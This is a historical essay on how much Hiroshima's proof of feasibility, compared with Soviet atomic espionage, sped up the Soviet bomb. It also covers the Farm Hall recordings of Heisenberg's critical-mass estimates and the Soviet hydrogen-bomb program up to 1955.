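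The bomb exploded on the morning of 29 August 1949 at a test site near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, with a force of about 22,000 tons of TNT. The Soviet government did not announce the test. American aircraft picked up radioactive debris within days, and Truman announced the explosion on 23 September.

Mikhail Meshcheryakov, a physicist whom the Soviet government had sent to observe the 1946 American tests in the Pacific, stood some kilometres from the explosion. Shortly afterward, Beria drove up from the command bunker and asked him whether it had looked like what he had seen in the Pacific.

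## Whether the proof mattered more than the stolen designs

The claim that Hiroshima revealed the bomb's only real secret began as an argument about American policy. *Why spy?* (Wellerstein, 2015) traces it to scientists who opposed calls for more secrecy in the late 1940s. They assumed secrecy was meant to preserve a permanent American monopoly, which they thought hopeless because scientists everywhere can study the same nature. Generals like Groves wanted only to make a rival's bomb more expensive and delay its arrival. Both sides could be right, since a country that was bound to get the bomb eventually could still save years by stealing a design.

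Applied to the Soviet Union, the argument has four premises:

1. Before August 1945, the Soviet leadership had details of how to build a bomb but had not committed the country to building one.
2. Hiroshima produced the commitment.
3. Commitment was the main thing the project lacked.
4. After the commitment, the stolen designs saved only a limited amount of time.

If all four are true, Hiroshima did more for the Soviet bomb than the spies did. But the proof of feasibility alone may not have done more than the spies, because the attack was also a threat, which could explain part of its effect.

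### Designs first, commitment later

The MAUD report and Fuchs's description of the plutonium bomb both reached Moscow before Stalin committed to a crash program. In his defence, the Soviet Union was fighting for survival for much of that time, and the full description arrived only in June 1945. Holloway also pointed out, in his interview for the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, that the Soviet project was already growing. However, Britain and the United States had acted on much less information. The intelligence had not led Stalin to commit by July 1945, but that doesn't show how long he would have hesitated in peacetime.

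The commitment came two weeks after Hiroshima. According to Carnegie Quarterly, Stalin now told Kurchatov to ask for whatever he liked. That timing could reflect the proof that a bomb worked, but it fits the end of the war and the new American threat equally well. The threat did depend on the proof, but a secret test that Stalin knew about could also have frightened him. Hiroshima very probably set the date of the commitment, but it is much less certain that Stalin still needed convincing that a bomb would work.

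The best evidence that the Soviet program had lacked commitment is how wrong the people who expected it to be slow were. Gordin notes in *How Long Until Armageddon?* that Groves correctly identified what would slow the Soviets down, including the uranium shortage and the damaged industry. But Groves did not anticipate that Stalin could force the whole economy towards a bomb while his people endured shortages. Britain, which had the same proof but no crash program on the Soviet scale, tested its first bomb only in October 1952.

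Uranium is the main difficulty for this premise. Groves's purchasing agency controlled 97 per cent of the world's known supply, according to Gordin, and Stalin's commitment alone could not produce ore. Prospectors found plenty once he made it a priority, but most of it was in places that the Red Army had only just occupied. Commitment was therefore the main thing missing in August 1945, but it would have achieved much less in 1943, before the Red Army had reached those deposits.

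### Estimates of the time saved

American officials made the first public estimates of the time spying had saved the Soviets after Fuchs confessed in early 1950. That November, Gordon Dean, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, told a magazine that Fuchs had sped up the Soviet bomb by one to two years, according to the newspaper report *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*. The following April, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951) put the saving at 18 months or more. The committee's staff had studied Fuchs, Greenglass, the British physicist Allan Nunn May and the Italian-born physicist Bruno Pontecorvo. Pontecorvo had fled to the Soviet Union in 1950, and the committee did not know whether he had spied before that.

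Later writers mostly give similar figures. In 1994 the Federation of American Scientists reported that the Western scientists who passed on secrets may together have saved the Soviet Union about two years, "according to some estimates", but did not say whose. Shamberg cites several publications for the view that using the American design saved a year. Carnegie Quarterly, summarizing Holloway's book, says that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without any intelligence.

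Counting from the actual test of 29 August 1949, these estimates imply the following dates.

| What the Soviet Union would have lacked | Estimated time saved | First test without it |
|---|---|---|
| Fuchs's information | 1 to 2 years | August 1950 to August 1951 |
| Information from Fuchs, Greenglass, May and Pontecorvo | At least 18 months | February 1951 or later |
| Information from all the Western scientists who spied | About 2 years | About August 1951 |
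| The American bomb design | 1 year | August 1950 |
| All intelligence about the American bomb | About 1⅓ to 3⅓ years | 1951 or 1952 |

If espionage saved one to two years, the Soviet test would otherwise have come in 1950 or 1951, five or six years after Stalin's decree instead of four. On these figures, espionage cut the time by between a fifth and a third.

The figures agree more closely than the reasoning behind them. Dean was estimating the effect of one man, Shamberg's figure covers one design, and Carnegie Quarterly's dates assume the Soviets had no intelligence at all. If Fuchs alone had saved two years, all the spies together should have saved more, unless the others told Moscow nothing new. Gordin describes a similar problem with the American forecasts of the late 1940s, which kept settling on "five years" although the forecasters meant different things by having a bomb.

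The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy estimated that if the United States had known early in the war what the Soviet Union learned from spies by the end of 1945, the American program would have been at least 18 months further ahead. This is an estimate about American scientists and industry. The committee also argued that spies had spared the Soviets costly false leads. The United States had built three plants to produce uranium-235, each using a different process, and after the war relied almost entirely on gaseous diffusion. But the Soviet government also built an electromagnetic separation plant. According to Shamberg, the Soviets needed it because their diffusion plant produced uranium that was only 75 per cent uranium-235, and they had to raise that to more than 90 per cent.

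Holloway, a historian, knew the Soviet project far better than any American official did in 1951. Carnegie Quarterly gives two reasons for his dates. Soviet physicists had made great progress on chain reactions before the German invasion, and they later developed a hydrogen bomb independently. Both are good reasons to think they could have built an atomic bomb without spies, but neither supports the date of 1951 in particular.

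The forecasts Gordin collected allow a rough check on how much espionage mattered, because none explicitly allowed for it. In 1946 the physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz predicted that another country would need about five years, which meant a bomb in 1951. In September 1948 the CIA gave mid-1950 as the earliest date and mid-1953 as the most probable. The Soviet test came about two years before Bethe and Seitz expected it and nearly four years before the CIA's most probable date. Spies account for some of the difference, but the forecasters also failed to foresee the uranium of Saxony and the scale of Stalin's forced labour.

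Soviet veterans argued more about who deserved credit for the bomb than about how many months the stolen designs had saved. After the Soviet Union collapsed, former intelligence officers, including Pavel Sudoplatov, presented themselves and their colleagues as the bomb's real creators. Khariton and Smirnov rejected this in *The Khariton version*, although Khariton admitted in 1992 that the first bomb was a copy. Both groups were defending their reputations. A May 1994 statement by the Russian Foreign Intelligence Service, which Shamberg quotes, deserves more weight because the service had good reason to claim credit but said that intelligence had played a subsidiary part.

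Wellerstein doubts that anyone can measure well how much time the stolen designs saved, because Soviet scientists repeated all the work themselves. Even so, they knew roughly what result to expect, which could help them recognize mistakes sooner.

### Oscar Seborer

In 2019 the historians Harvey Klehr and John Earl Haynes identified a fourth Soviet spy at Los Alamos, an American soldier named Oscar Seborer. According to The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019), a member of his spy ring had told an informant that Seborer handed over "the formula for the 'A' bomb". The New York Times reported in January 2020 that Seborer probably knew more than the other three spies and had been crucial to how fast Moscow copied the bomb.

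Carr (2020), in *Oscar Seborer*, checked this against records at Los Alamos and found nothing to support it. Seborer, who had studied electrical engineering, arrived in December 1944 and worked mainly in the group that developed the circuit for firing all the bomb's detonators simultaneously. He would have known that circuit, some measuring techniques and perhaps something about assembling the weapon, but nothing about making plutonium and little about the physics of the explosion. Carr judges his information about as valuable as Greenglass's and far less valuable than that of Fuchs, a senior theorist who attended meetings across the laboratory. No record shows what Seborer stole, and nobody knows what he did in his earlier post at Oak Ridge.

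The Soviet designers did, however, need his circuit. Shamberg writes that they had intelligence on the nuclear charge but none on how to detonate it. If that is right, either Seborer never passed on the circuit's design or it never reached the people building the bomb. His exposure gives no reason to revise Holloway's dates, because they depend on what Soviet scientists received, and finding another supplier does not add to that.

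### The design and the plutonium

Most of these estimates treat a year saved by the designers as a year saved by the project. That is true only if the designers were on the critical path. Two long tasks ran side by side, designing the bomb and making the plutonium, and the final preparations could not begin until both were complete. The date of the test was therefore

*T* = max(*D*, *P*) + *c*

where *D* is the date when the design was ready, *P* is the date of the first plutonium metal, and *c* is the time needed to make the core and prepare the test. According to Shamberg, the designers had solved all their problems by January 1949. The metal followed on 16 April, and the test came four and a half months after that. The designers were thus about three months ahead of the plutonium, and the first three months of any delay on their side would have cost nothing.

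| What the project loses | Design ready | Plutonium ready | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the actual dates) | January 1949 | April 1949 | August 1949 |
| A stolen design worth 3 months | April 1949 | April 1949 | August 1949 |
| A stolen design worth 12 months | January 1950 | April 1949 | May 1950 |
| A stolen design worth 24 months | January 1951 | April 1949 | May 1951 |
| Reactor knowledge worth 12 months | January 1949 | April 1950 | August 1950 |
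| Both, worth 12 months each | January 1950 | April 1950 | August 1950 |

Saving a year on the design brought the test forward by about nine months, while saving a year on the reactors would have brought it forward by the full twelve. These gains can't be added together, because losing both kinds of help would have delayed the test by no more than losing the reactor knowledge alone.

Three months is a small margin, so the plutonium bottleneck makes the stolen design less valuable but not worthless. The designers were late even with that design. In February 1948 the government conceded that they had missed their deadlines for the main components because the work was new and unforeseen difficulties arose, and gave them until March 1949. They might have finished before then if the plutonium had been ready, since people seldom hurry to finish something that will then sit waiting. If so, the true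 margin was wider and the design was worth less.

The calculation also changes the relative importance of the secrets Fuchs gave away. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy called him the great betrayer of both the bomb and the theory behind gaseous diffusion. But the bomb tested in 1949 used plutonium, so nothing he revealed about enriching uranium-235 brought that test forward, although it helped with later bombs.

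Stolen knowledge about reactors could have saved more time, but it is harder to trace. The committee thought Fuchs had left a broad gap in the information about reactors, since he knew more about uranium-235 than about plutonium production. Perhaps May filled part of it. He had visited the Metallurgical Laboratory three times, understood some of the problems of building the Hanford reactors, and confessed to sending Moscow a general report on atomic energy. The committee's suggestion that Pontecorvo supplied reactor data from 1943 was speculation. Soviet reactor specialists did receive intelligence, but leaks and corrosion still shut down their first production reactor.

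Some of the most useful reactor information was also in the Smyth Report. Without spies, Kurchatov would still have known from August 1945 that large graphite reactors could make plutonium for a bomb. He would have lost about two years of earlier design work on his experimental reactor, but he could not have run that reactor without uranium. So even the reactor intelligence may have saved less time than its place on the critical path suggests.

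### The bomb of 1951

The Soviet Union's own design provides a test of the estimates because it shows roughly how long the designers needed when they were not copying. Shamberg reports that experimental work on it began in the spring of 1948. In 1949 four scientists produced a report showing that it would be better than the American design. The bomb exploded on 24 September 1951 with a force of 38,000 tons of TNT. It weighed almost half as much as the copy and was nearly twice as powerful.

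The design bureau's own design took about three years and five months to go from the first experiments to a test. The bureau's laboratories had begun work in the spring of 1947. If they had worked on their own design from the start and taken equally long, they would have tested it around September 1950, about thirteen months after the actual first test. That delay is close to the one-year estimate that Shamberg cites.

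The agreement may be partly luck. By 1951 the designers had already built and exploded one bomb, so they had more experience than they would have had in 1947, and copying had taught them a good deal about implosion. This shortened the work on their own design, which makes the estimate of thirteen months too low. Other differences make it too high. The designers had divided a small staff between two bombs, and Khariton and Smirnov wrote, in a passage Shamberg quotes, that choosing the American design had forced them to slow down their own. They were also under less pressure after August 1949, and a first bomb would not have needed to be as light or powerful as their 1951 design.

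Shamberg says that the September 1951 bomb used highly enriched uranium, but it was more probably an all-plutonium device. A bomb with a core of both materials followed on 18 October. The date of an all-plutonium bomb is better evidence of how long the designers took, because a uranium bomb would also have had to wait for the late enrichment plants.

The 1951 bomb at least makes it hard to argue that Soviet scientists could not have designed a bomb without Fuchs. If they could have built it without what they learned from copying the stolen design, the copy could have saved them at most about two years.

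### The case for a larger effect

A case for the spies has to start from that proviso. Besides the bomb's design, Fuchs gave the Soviets a warning about spontaneous fission in plutonium. Without it, Soviet designers might have spent 1946 on a plutonium gun and then had to start again. Los Alamos discovered the problem in 1944 and took about a year to get implosion working, with far more people than Khariton had.

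The intelligence had also guided Kurchatov since 1942, including in his choice of plutonium. Without any of this intelligence, the Special Committee would have begun work in August 1945 with scientists who had not yet chosen a route. The Smyth Report could have replaced only some of that knowledge.

Gordin adds that no country has ever built a bomb faster than the Manhattan Project, which took three and a half years. The Soviet Union took four, with a ruined economy and hardly any uranium at the start. The New York Review of Books calls this an impressive achievement, and it is fair to suspect that a project with such handicaps needed a great deal of help to come so close to the American time. Carr considers Fuchs's contribution decisive, and cites the view of Khariton, who had no reason to exaggerate how much a spy had helped his own laboratory, that the whole Soviet people should be deeply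 grateful to Fuchs.

These arguments make a delay of two years more plausible than one, and Holloway's later date of 1952 is possible. They do not support a delay of ten years, because by 1946 the Soviet Union had the physicists, the uranium, the government's full support and the Smyth Report.

### If the United States had not used the bomb

To judge whether the proof mattered more than the stolen designs, we also need to know what would have happened if the Trinity test had succeeded but the United States had neither used the bomb nor announced it.

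Even without Hiroshima, Stalin would have known that an atomic bomb could be built. His agents had warned him to expect a test in July, and according to Shamberg, Fuchs later passed on the results. Truman had already mentioned the weapon at Potsdam, where, according to three Soviet memoirs, Stalin said that his own project must go faster. If those memoirs are accurate, he had started to commit himself to a faster program thirteen days before Hiroshima. Holloway believes that Stalin would have wanted a bomb whatever Truman told him beforehand. According to Carnegie Quarterly's summary, the danger Stalin saw was the American monopoly, and that would have existed even if no city had been destroyed.

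But giving the bomb priority in a ruined economy was harder than wanting one. Without Hiroshima, the news of Trinity would have come from spies, and Beria, who doubted even his own scientists, would hardly have accepted an agent's account of an explosion in New Mexico without more evidence. Officials who stood to lose steel and engineers to the project could have asked why the Americans had not used such a weapon if they had one.

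The comparison then depends on how long Stalin would have waited without the public proof. For the proof to have mattered more than the espionage, its absence must have delayed the crash program by more than the one to two years that espionage saved, which means until after August 1946 or, on the higher estimate, after August 1947. That seems unlikely, because by then he would have had several independent accounts of Trinity, his army would no longer have been at war, and half a million Americans who had worked on the project would have started to talk. A delay of several months, or perhaps a year, is easier to believe. On that guess, the public proof saved the Soviet Union no more time than the espionage did, and possibly less.

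This result depends heavily on the spies, however, because they would have told Stalin about Trinity. Without them and without Hiroshima, he would have had only Truman's vague remark, some missing journal articles and his own physicists' calculations, and he might have hesitated for years. The public demonstration would have mattered much more to a Soviet Union without agents at Los Alamos, and it may have mattered much more to other countries that had none.

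The original argument is right about the importance of Stalin's commitment but overstates the importance of Hiroshima as proof that a bomb could be built. His decision to build one, whatever it took, mattered more than the stolen designs, because a laboratory of a hundred people could not have produced the plutonium, whatever design it had. But he had several reasons for the decision, and his spies could have given him much of the evidence that Hiroshima made public.

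### How the proof and the designs worked together

The explosions and the spies' reports were both evidence that a bomb would work, so either could partly substitute for the other. But each made the other more useful for actually building the bomb.

Kurchatov, like Beria, had feared that the intelligence might be fabricated, and the explosions made it far more credible. Khariton's staff still had to check the stolen description, but they now knew that the design had probably worked and could concentrate on its details. The government was in a hurry, and it learned from the reports which work to skip. Without them, Stalin would have spent money on more false starts, such as a plutonium gun.

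The choice of the American design for the first test also depended on the proof. Shamberg writes that Stalin and his aides did not fully trust their scientists to produce an original design and wanted the American one. If nobody had tested it, Khariton would have had two unproven designs and much less reason to prefer the foreign one. So some of the year that the stolen design saved was due to the explosions, which had shown that it worked.

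## The German physicists at Farm Hall

The Soviet project had stolen designs as well as the proof from Hiroshima, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. Ten German nuclear scientists held prisoner at Farm Hall, a country house near Cambridge, England, had only the proof. They learned of Hiroshima from the BBC in August 1945, while British officers were secretly recording their conversations. Over the next eight days Werner Heisenberg, the best known of them, went from saying that a bomb needed about a ton of uranium-235 to calculating that it needed less than twenty kilograms.

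### What the German project had reached

Otto Hahn, one of the ten, had discovered fission in Berlin with Fritz Strassmann in December 1938. The German army started a research program the following year, and about a hundred scientists eventually worked on it. In February 1942 Heisenberg, in *A Lecture on Bomb Physics*, told senior officials that pure uranium-235 would be an explosive of "unimaginable force". He added that a reactor would produce a new element, number 94 (plutonium), which would very probably explode too and be easier to extract. He therefore knew of both routes to a bomb more than three years before Hiroshima.

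That June the scientists told Albert Speer, the armaments minister, that with the available resources they would need at least three to five years to build a bomb. The government let them continue reactor research at low priority. Walther Bothe, a physicist in Heidelberg, had tested impure graphite and wrongly concluded that graphite could not slow neutrons in a reactor. The project therefore depended on heavy water from a Norwegian plant that the Allies bombed and sabotaged. The last German reactor experiment failed in the spring of 1945, more than two years after the Americans had a reactor running in Chicago.

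The German physicists thought they were ahead of the Americans. In May 1945 Heisenberg asked his captor and old friend, the physicist Samuel Goudsmit, about American work on a bomb, and Goudsmit replied that Americans had had more important things to do. After Hiroshima, Hahn remarked that British and American journals had published nothing on uranium fission since January 1940. In 1942 Flerov had correctly concluded from the same silence that the Americans were working on a bomb in secret. Wellerstein (2013), in *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?*, suspects that Hahn understood the silence only in retrospect.

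### The recordings

British intelligence hid microphones in the house before the prisoners arrived on 3 July. According to Physics Today's *The elusive truth of Farm Hall* (2022), the listeners recorded conversations on shellac discs, transcribed the parts they considered important, and resurfaced the discs for reuse. They were most interested in what the Germans knew about building bombs, so the transcripts are fullest on that subject. Only the English translation survives, except for a few passages, and nobody can check a doubtful number against the recordings.

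Major T. H. Rittner, the officer in charge, compiled regular reports, and the first copy went to Groves. Goudsmit drew on them for a book in 1947, and Groves quoted them in his memoirs in 1962. The British government released the transcripts only in 1992, after the presidents of the Royal Society and the British Academy and others petitioned for them.

### The evening of 6 August

GHDI's *Transcript of Surreptitiously Taped Conversations among German Nuclear Physicists at Farm Hall* reprints much of Rittner's report on that night. Shortly before dinner, Rittner told Hahn that the BBC had announced the dropping of an atomic bomb. Hahn felt responsible for the deaths and needed a lot of alcohol before he could go down and tell the others.

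Heisenberg asked whether the announcement had used the word "uranium". When the others said no, he decided that the bomb had nothing to do with atoms. He suggested that some American dilettante had bluffed the authorities, or that chemists had found a much more powerful explosive. He could believe that the Allies had ten tons of enriched uranium, but not ten tons of pure uranium-235. Hahn objected that Heisenberg used to say 50 kilograms would be enough, but Heisenberg would not commit himself to a figure. *Bomb Apologetics* (1995), by Bernstein and Cassidy, prints longer excerpts in which he said that the amount might be 50, 500 or 5,000 kilograms and that the Germans did not know the order of magnitude.

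Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, Heisenberg's younger colleague, also doubted that the bomb used uranium. But at the same dinner he made the proof-of-feasibility argument as clearly as Wiener later did. He said that if the bomb was easy to build and the Allies knew it, "they know that we will soon find out how to do it".

At nine o'clock the prisoners all listened to the official announcement, and Rittner reported that they were stunned that the news was genuine. They then began to discuss how the Americans had made the bomb. Paul Harteck, a physical chemist, suggested enormous numbers of mass spectrographs, instruments that sort atoms by mass with magnets. Karl Wirtz, a specialist in heavy water and isotope separation, proposed diffusion or a photochemical process. The plants at Oak Ridge had used both magnets and diffusion. The prisoners' guesses support Smyth and Tolman's assumption that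 competent scientists could work out some facts once they knew the project had succeeded. However, the prisoners could not tell which of their guesses were right, and photochemistry was a dead end.

The public statements even misled the physicists. The next morning Weizsäcker read in a newspaper that the Allies could not control atomic energy, and concluded that they had no working reactor. That evening, after a broadcast by Sir John Anderson, the minister who had overseen the British project, Heisenberg thought that German reactor research might still be worth money to the Allies. In fact, the reactors at Hanford had already made the plutonium for the bomb dropped on Nagasaki two days later.

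### From a ton to nineteen kilograms

Late on 6 August Hahn and Heisenberg talked alone. Heisenberg guessed that if each of 100,000 mass spectrographs separated a milligram a day, the Americans would get about 30 kilograms of uranium-235 a year. Hahn asked whether they would need that much. Heisenberg thought so, but admitted that "quite honestly I have never worked it out" because he had never believed anyone could obtain the pure isotope.

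Heisenberg then tried to work out the bomb's size on the spot. A large explosion requires the number of neutrons to double about eighty times. He assumed that a neutron travels about 6 centimetres before it causes a fission, and that each step goes in a random direction. After eighty steps, a neutron's descendants will typically be √80 × 6, or about 54, centimetres from the start. He took this distance as the radius of the bomb and put its weight at "about a ton".

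Bernstein and Cassidy point out that a uranium sphere of that size would weigh 13 tons, three tons more than any bomber of the war could carry. They also put the real distance between fissions nearer to 17 centimetres. With that figure, Heisenberg's method would have given an even less accurate answer, a radius of about a metre and a half and a weight of about 280 tons.

His mistake was in the concept. A chain reaction does not need to keep one neutron's descendants inside the uranium for all eighty rounds. Many neutrons can escape, as long as fission produces new ones faster than they leak out. Heisenberg made this balance the basis of the lecture he gave the other prisoners on 14 August. Meyer and Schwarz (2015), in *The Theory of Nuclear Explosives That Heisenberg Did not Present*, compare it with the introductory lectures at Los Alamos and find that both start from the same equation:

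∂*n*/∂*t* = *D*∇²*n* + *νn*

Here *n* is the density of neutrons, the term with *D* describes how they spread out and escape, and *ν* is the net rate at which fission multiplies them. For a core inside a thick casing that scatters neutrons back, escape and multiplication balance at a radius of (π/2)√(*D*/*ν*). The number eighty no longer appears in the calculation, and Heisenberg got a radius of 6.2 centimetres.

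| Date | Source of the estimate | Uranium-235 needed |
|---|---|---|
| February 1942 | Unsigned report to the German army | 10 to 100 kg |
| 6 August 1945, at dinner | Heisenberg | 50, 500 or 5,000 kg |
| 6 August 1945, late evening | Heisenberg, radius of 54 cm | "About a ton" (really 13 tons) |
| 14 August 1945 | Heisenberg, radius of 6.2 cm with a casing | 16 to 19 kg |
| Accepted value | Pure metal without a casing | 46 to 58 kg |

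Bernstein, writing in The New York Review of Books, gives Heisenberg's result as 16 kilograms, although a solid uranium sphere with Heisenberg's radius of 6.2 centimetres weighs about 19. Bernstein compares the result with an accepted value of 58 kilograms, which is for bare metal. Heisenberg's answer was very good by the fairer comparison, which is with the 15 kilograms that the Los Alamos lectures of 1943 gave for a core in a thick uranium casing.

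By 14 August Heisenberg had corrected the definition of critical mass, included the multiplication of neutrons, which his first method had in effect left out, and allowed for the casing. His nuclear data were still guesses, because Germany had never had any separated uranium-235 or plutonium to measure and he could not measure anything at Farm Hall. Some of his accuracy was therefore probably luck. Bernstein and Cassidy doubt that he understood the physics of a bomb in depth even then, since the Germans had not seriously investigated the details of building one.

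### What Heisenberg had known before

Historians disagree about whether Heisenberg learned the answer that week or already knew it. If he already knew it, he needed the eight days only to prepare a lecture.

The historian Paul Lawrence Rose argued that Heisenberg made the random-walk mistake in 1940 and believed it throughout the war. In his letter *Heisenberg, the bomb and the historical record*, Rose wrote that Heisenberg misunderstood critical mass and calculated it in tons. The physicist Amand Lucas builds on this in Europhysics News (2007), arguing that Frisch and Peierls's figure, which was far too low, encouraged the British to go ahead, while a figure in tons would have discouraged the Germans. The evidence for his claim about the Germans is weak. Meyer and Schwarz show that Rose misread a ratio in Heisenberg's 1939 report, and the army's estimate of 10 to 100 kilograms is hard to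 reconcile with the idea that the whole project believed a bomb would need tons.

Bernstein thinks Heisenberg never seriously attempted the calculation and that someone else must have produced the army's figure. Hans Bethe, who had led the theorists at Los Alamos, thought much the same. *Werner Heisenberg (1901-1976)* quotes Bethe's conclusion that the two Farm Hall explanations prove Heisenberg "did not work on a bomb" and could have derived the information if he had tried. Gottstein, who is more sympathetic, writes that Heisenberg refrained from calculating a precise value and was relieved to be spared a moral decision.

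Meyer and Schwarz argue that Heisenberg knew how little material a bomb needed and hid it. They attribute the army's estimate to him and cite Hahn's memory of fifty kilograms. They also cite the physicist Manfred von Ardenne, who recalled Heisenberg telling him during the war that a few kilograms would be enough. They argue that Heisenberg hoped to trade German research for concessions and thought there might be microphones, so he gave a figure he knew was far too large. In their account, he used the random walk with Hahn, a chemist, because it was easy to explain.

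This is hard to believe. A month earlier, when another prisoner wondered whether there were microphones, Heisenberg had laughed and said the British were too old-fashioned for Gestapo methods. If he was only keeping things simple for Hahn, he had no need to volunteer that he had never worked out the critical mass. And if he was hiding it from eavesdroppers on 6 August, he would hardly have explained how to calculate it in the same house on 14 August.

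However, his accounts of his own past were unreliable. On 6 August he said that when an official had asked him a year earlier whether the Americans could have a uranium bomb, he had answered no "with complete conviction". The next day he told what seems to be the same story, but said he had answered that it was absolutely possible.

Heisenberg had most likely heard or guessed a figure in kilograms and passed it on without having derived it. That would explain Hahn's memory and the confusion on 6 August. The debate continues, and McCauley (2024) argues in *Heisenberg's 1939 reactor theory, Serber's 1943 Los Alamos Primer* that scholars have still not properly understood the 1939 report.

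### What the news added

If Heisenberg really had left the calculation undone, the news gave him a reason to do it, since he no longer doubted that someone could obtain pure uranium-235. It also showed that his first answer of a ton was wrong. An aircraft had carried the bomb, and at his own guess of 30 kilograms a year, the Americans would have needed more than thirty years to collect a ton. Unlike Wiener's codebreaker, who knows only that a solution exists, Heisenberg also knew roughly how large the answer had to be.

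Some of this came from sources other than the explosion. The announcements gave the project's cost, £500 million, and the bomb's power, and the prisoners used workforce figures from the news to judge the scale of the American plants. Hahn had reminded Heisenberg of the fifty kilograms before anyone believed the news. By the time of the lecture, newspapers had also had two days to cover the Smyth Report, which gave a range of 2 to 100 kilograms.

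Heisenberg's earlier work mattered even more. His 1939 report had used the same diffusion theory for a reactor and contained a formula for the radius at which a chain reaction sustains itself. He only had to apply it to fast neutrons in pure uranium-235. A physicist without that background could not have done this in eight days. Heisenberg could probably have done it at any point in the war. In Shevlane and Dafoe's terms, he had long been able to find the knowledge unaided but had not looked for it.

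The prisoners' talk about money suggests that proof might have had a larger effect if it had come earlier. Erich Bagge, one of the younger physicists, said that if Germany had spent ten billion marks on a bomb and failed, all its physicists would have lost their heads. Heisenberg said they would not have had the moral courage in 1942 to recommend assigning 120,000 men to one. Proof would have made such a recommendation much safer, just as Hiroshima made it safer for Soviet officials to hand over steel. But the prisoners were already preparing excuses. Weizsäcker said on 7 August that history would record a peaceful German reactor and a ghastly Allied weapon, although the German reactor had never worked. Max von Laue, a physicist held with them who had taken no part in the project, later called this story the *Lesart*, the agreed version. The prisoners' remarks about motives are therefore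 weaker evidence than Heisenberg's arithmetic.

Farm Hall shows that proof that a bomb can be built can speed up theory within days if the theorist is already well prepared. It cannot show how much such proof speeds up the construction of plants, because the prisoners had no laboratory, uranium or workers. Heisenberg thought a bomb was fairly simple for anyone who understood fission, apart from separating the isotopes. Wirtz recalled that the Germans had one man working on a separation method for which the Americans might have had ten thousand. Khariton and Zeldovich had made a similar calculation eight years before the Soviet test.

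## The hydrogen bomb, 1952 to 1955

Soviet physicists still lacked the central idea behind the hydrogen bomb when the United States demonstrated it, whereas Heisenberg already had the theory he needed when he heard about Hiroshima. The American device, code-named Mike, exploded on a Pacific atoll on 1 November 1952 with a force of about ten megatons (ten million tons of TNT). The Soviet Union tested a bomb of the same general kind three years and three weeks later, on 22 November 1955.

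### Why more material was not enough

A hydrogen, or thermonuclear, bomb gets much of its energy from fusion, the joining of light nuclei such as those of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. A fission, or atomic, bomb has to supply the enormous heat that fusion requires, so a country needs one first.

From 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worked on a design called the Super, in which a fission bomb would start fusion at one end of a mass of deuterium and the reaction would spread through the rest. Hirsch and Mathews (1990), in *The H-Bomb*, reconstruct its failure from a secret history that Hans Bethe wrote in May 1952. Calculations in 1950 by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, with Fermi and others, indicated that the deuterium would lose heat faster than fusion could replace it, so adding more deuterium would not help. Tritium, a rarer form of hydrogen, fuses more easily, but the design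 would have needed huge amounts of it. A reactor that made one kilogram of tritium could have made about 70 kilograms of plutonium instead, enough for about a dozen atomic bombs.

In early 1951 Ulam and Teller found a different approach, a two-stage weapon in which the energy of a fission bomb compresses a separate supply of fusion fuel. Bethe thought the discovery had depended on so many accidents that it would be a remarkable coincidence if the Soviet project took a similar course.

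### The stolen plan for the Super

Fuchs attended a conference on the Super at Los Alamos in April 1946, and in 1948 he gave Soviet intelligence an account of the work. Bethe argued in 1952 that the information could only have misled the Soviets, because by 1950 "every important point" of the 1946 program had turned out to be wrong. Teller disagreed. He thought the early ideas could have led to the right one, and he feared that Fuchs had also disclosed a principle from the 1946 conference that later became central to the two-stage design.

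Russian archives have since shown that both men were partly right. Goncharov, a weapons physicist in the Soviet program since the 1950s, used them to write its history in *The Race Accelerates*. Fuchs had passed on the principle Teller was worried about, although he later told the FBI that he had not. Soviet designers kept the arrangement based on this principle only as a backup, because it was more complicated than the one they preferred, and they did not study it mathematically. The Soviet Union therefore had an important piece of the method for about six years without recognizing it. Holloway points out in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* that Teller and Ulam did not see the principle's significance either until about March 1951.

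The stolen plutonium bomb design had been much more useful because two explosions had shown that it worked. Nobody had tested the ideas in the 1946 papers, so readers in Moscow had no way to tell the good one from the bad ones.

The papers' one useful effect was to convince Soviet leaders that the Americans were working hard on a hydrogen bomb, according to Scientific American's *The Riddle of the Third Idea*, and the government responded by setting up a second team of theorists. In his interview for the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, Holloway says that officials gave the intelligence to Zeldovich's existing team but not to the new one, under the physicist Igor Tamm. Within months one of Tamm's students, Andrei Sakharov, had invented a design called the layer cake, which alternated layers of fissile material and fusion fuel. Zeldovich's team went on studying the Soviet version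 of the Super, called the Tube, until the government abandoned it at the beginning of 1954.

Sakharov's team produced a working bomb without the stolen papers, while Zeldovich's team, which had them, spent years on a design that could not work. The papers were not the only difference, since the teams had different members and Sakharov was exceptionally able. His design also had a limit on its explosive power, which the Super was supposed to avoid. Still, Zeldovich was one of the best theorists in the country, and he repeated the American mistake even though he had the papers.

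The 1950 calculations that ruled out the Super would have been more valuable to him than the plan itself. Fuchs could not supply them because he had left Los Alamos in 1946 and confessed in January 1950. Soviet theorists ruled out the Super more than three years after the Americans did.

### A commitment without a demonstration

In the summer of 1949, Soviet physicists told Beria that a hydrogen bomb was probably possible and recommended going ahead. He did nothing, because he was preoccupied with the atomic bomb test. On 31 January 1950, Truman announced that the United States would continue work on a hydrogen bomb. The Special Committee discussed the Soviet project within four days, and on 26 February the government ordered work on both the layer cake and the Tube. Beria told Stalin that the weapon would be difficult and expensive, but that the country needed it because the enemy was going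 to have one.

Nobody had yet demonstrated a hydrogen bomb. The Americans did not even have a workable design, and calculations ruled out the Super within months. In the earlier formula, Truman's announcement mainly raised *V*, the value of having the bomb. It may also have raised *p*, if Beria assumed that American experts would not have advised their president to pursue something impossible. The cost *C* had fallen too, since the atomic bomb no longer needed everyone's attention. Even so, the episode supports the view that fear of an American monopoly could move the Soviet leadership without proof that a weapon would work.

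### What Moscow knew about Mike

The Mike test proved that a two-stage bomb was possible, but few people in Moscow could have known this. Holloway says Soviet officials did not know how powerful the explosion had been. A memorandum to Malenkov, who became prime minister after Stalin's death in March 1953, said only that the Americans seemed to have carried out a thermonuclear test, or one with some thermonuclear element.

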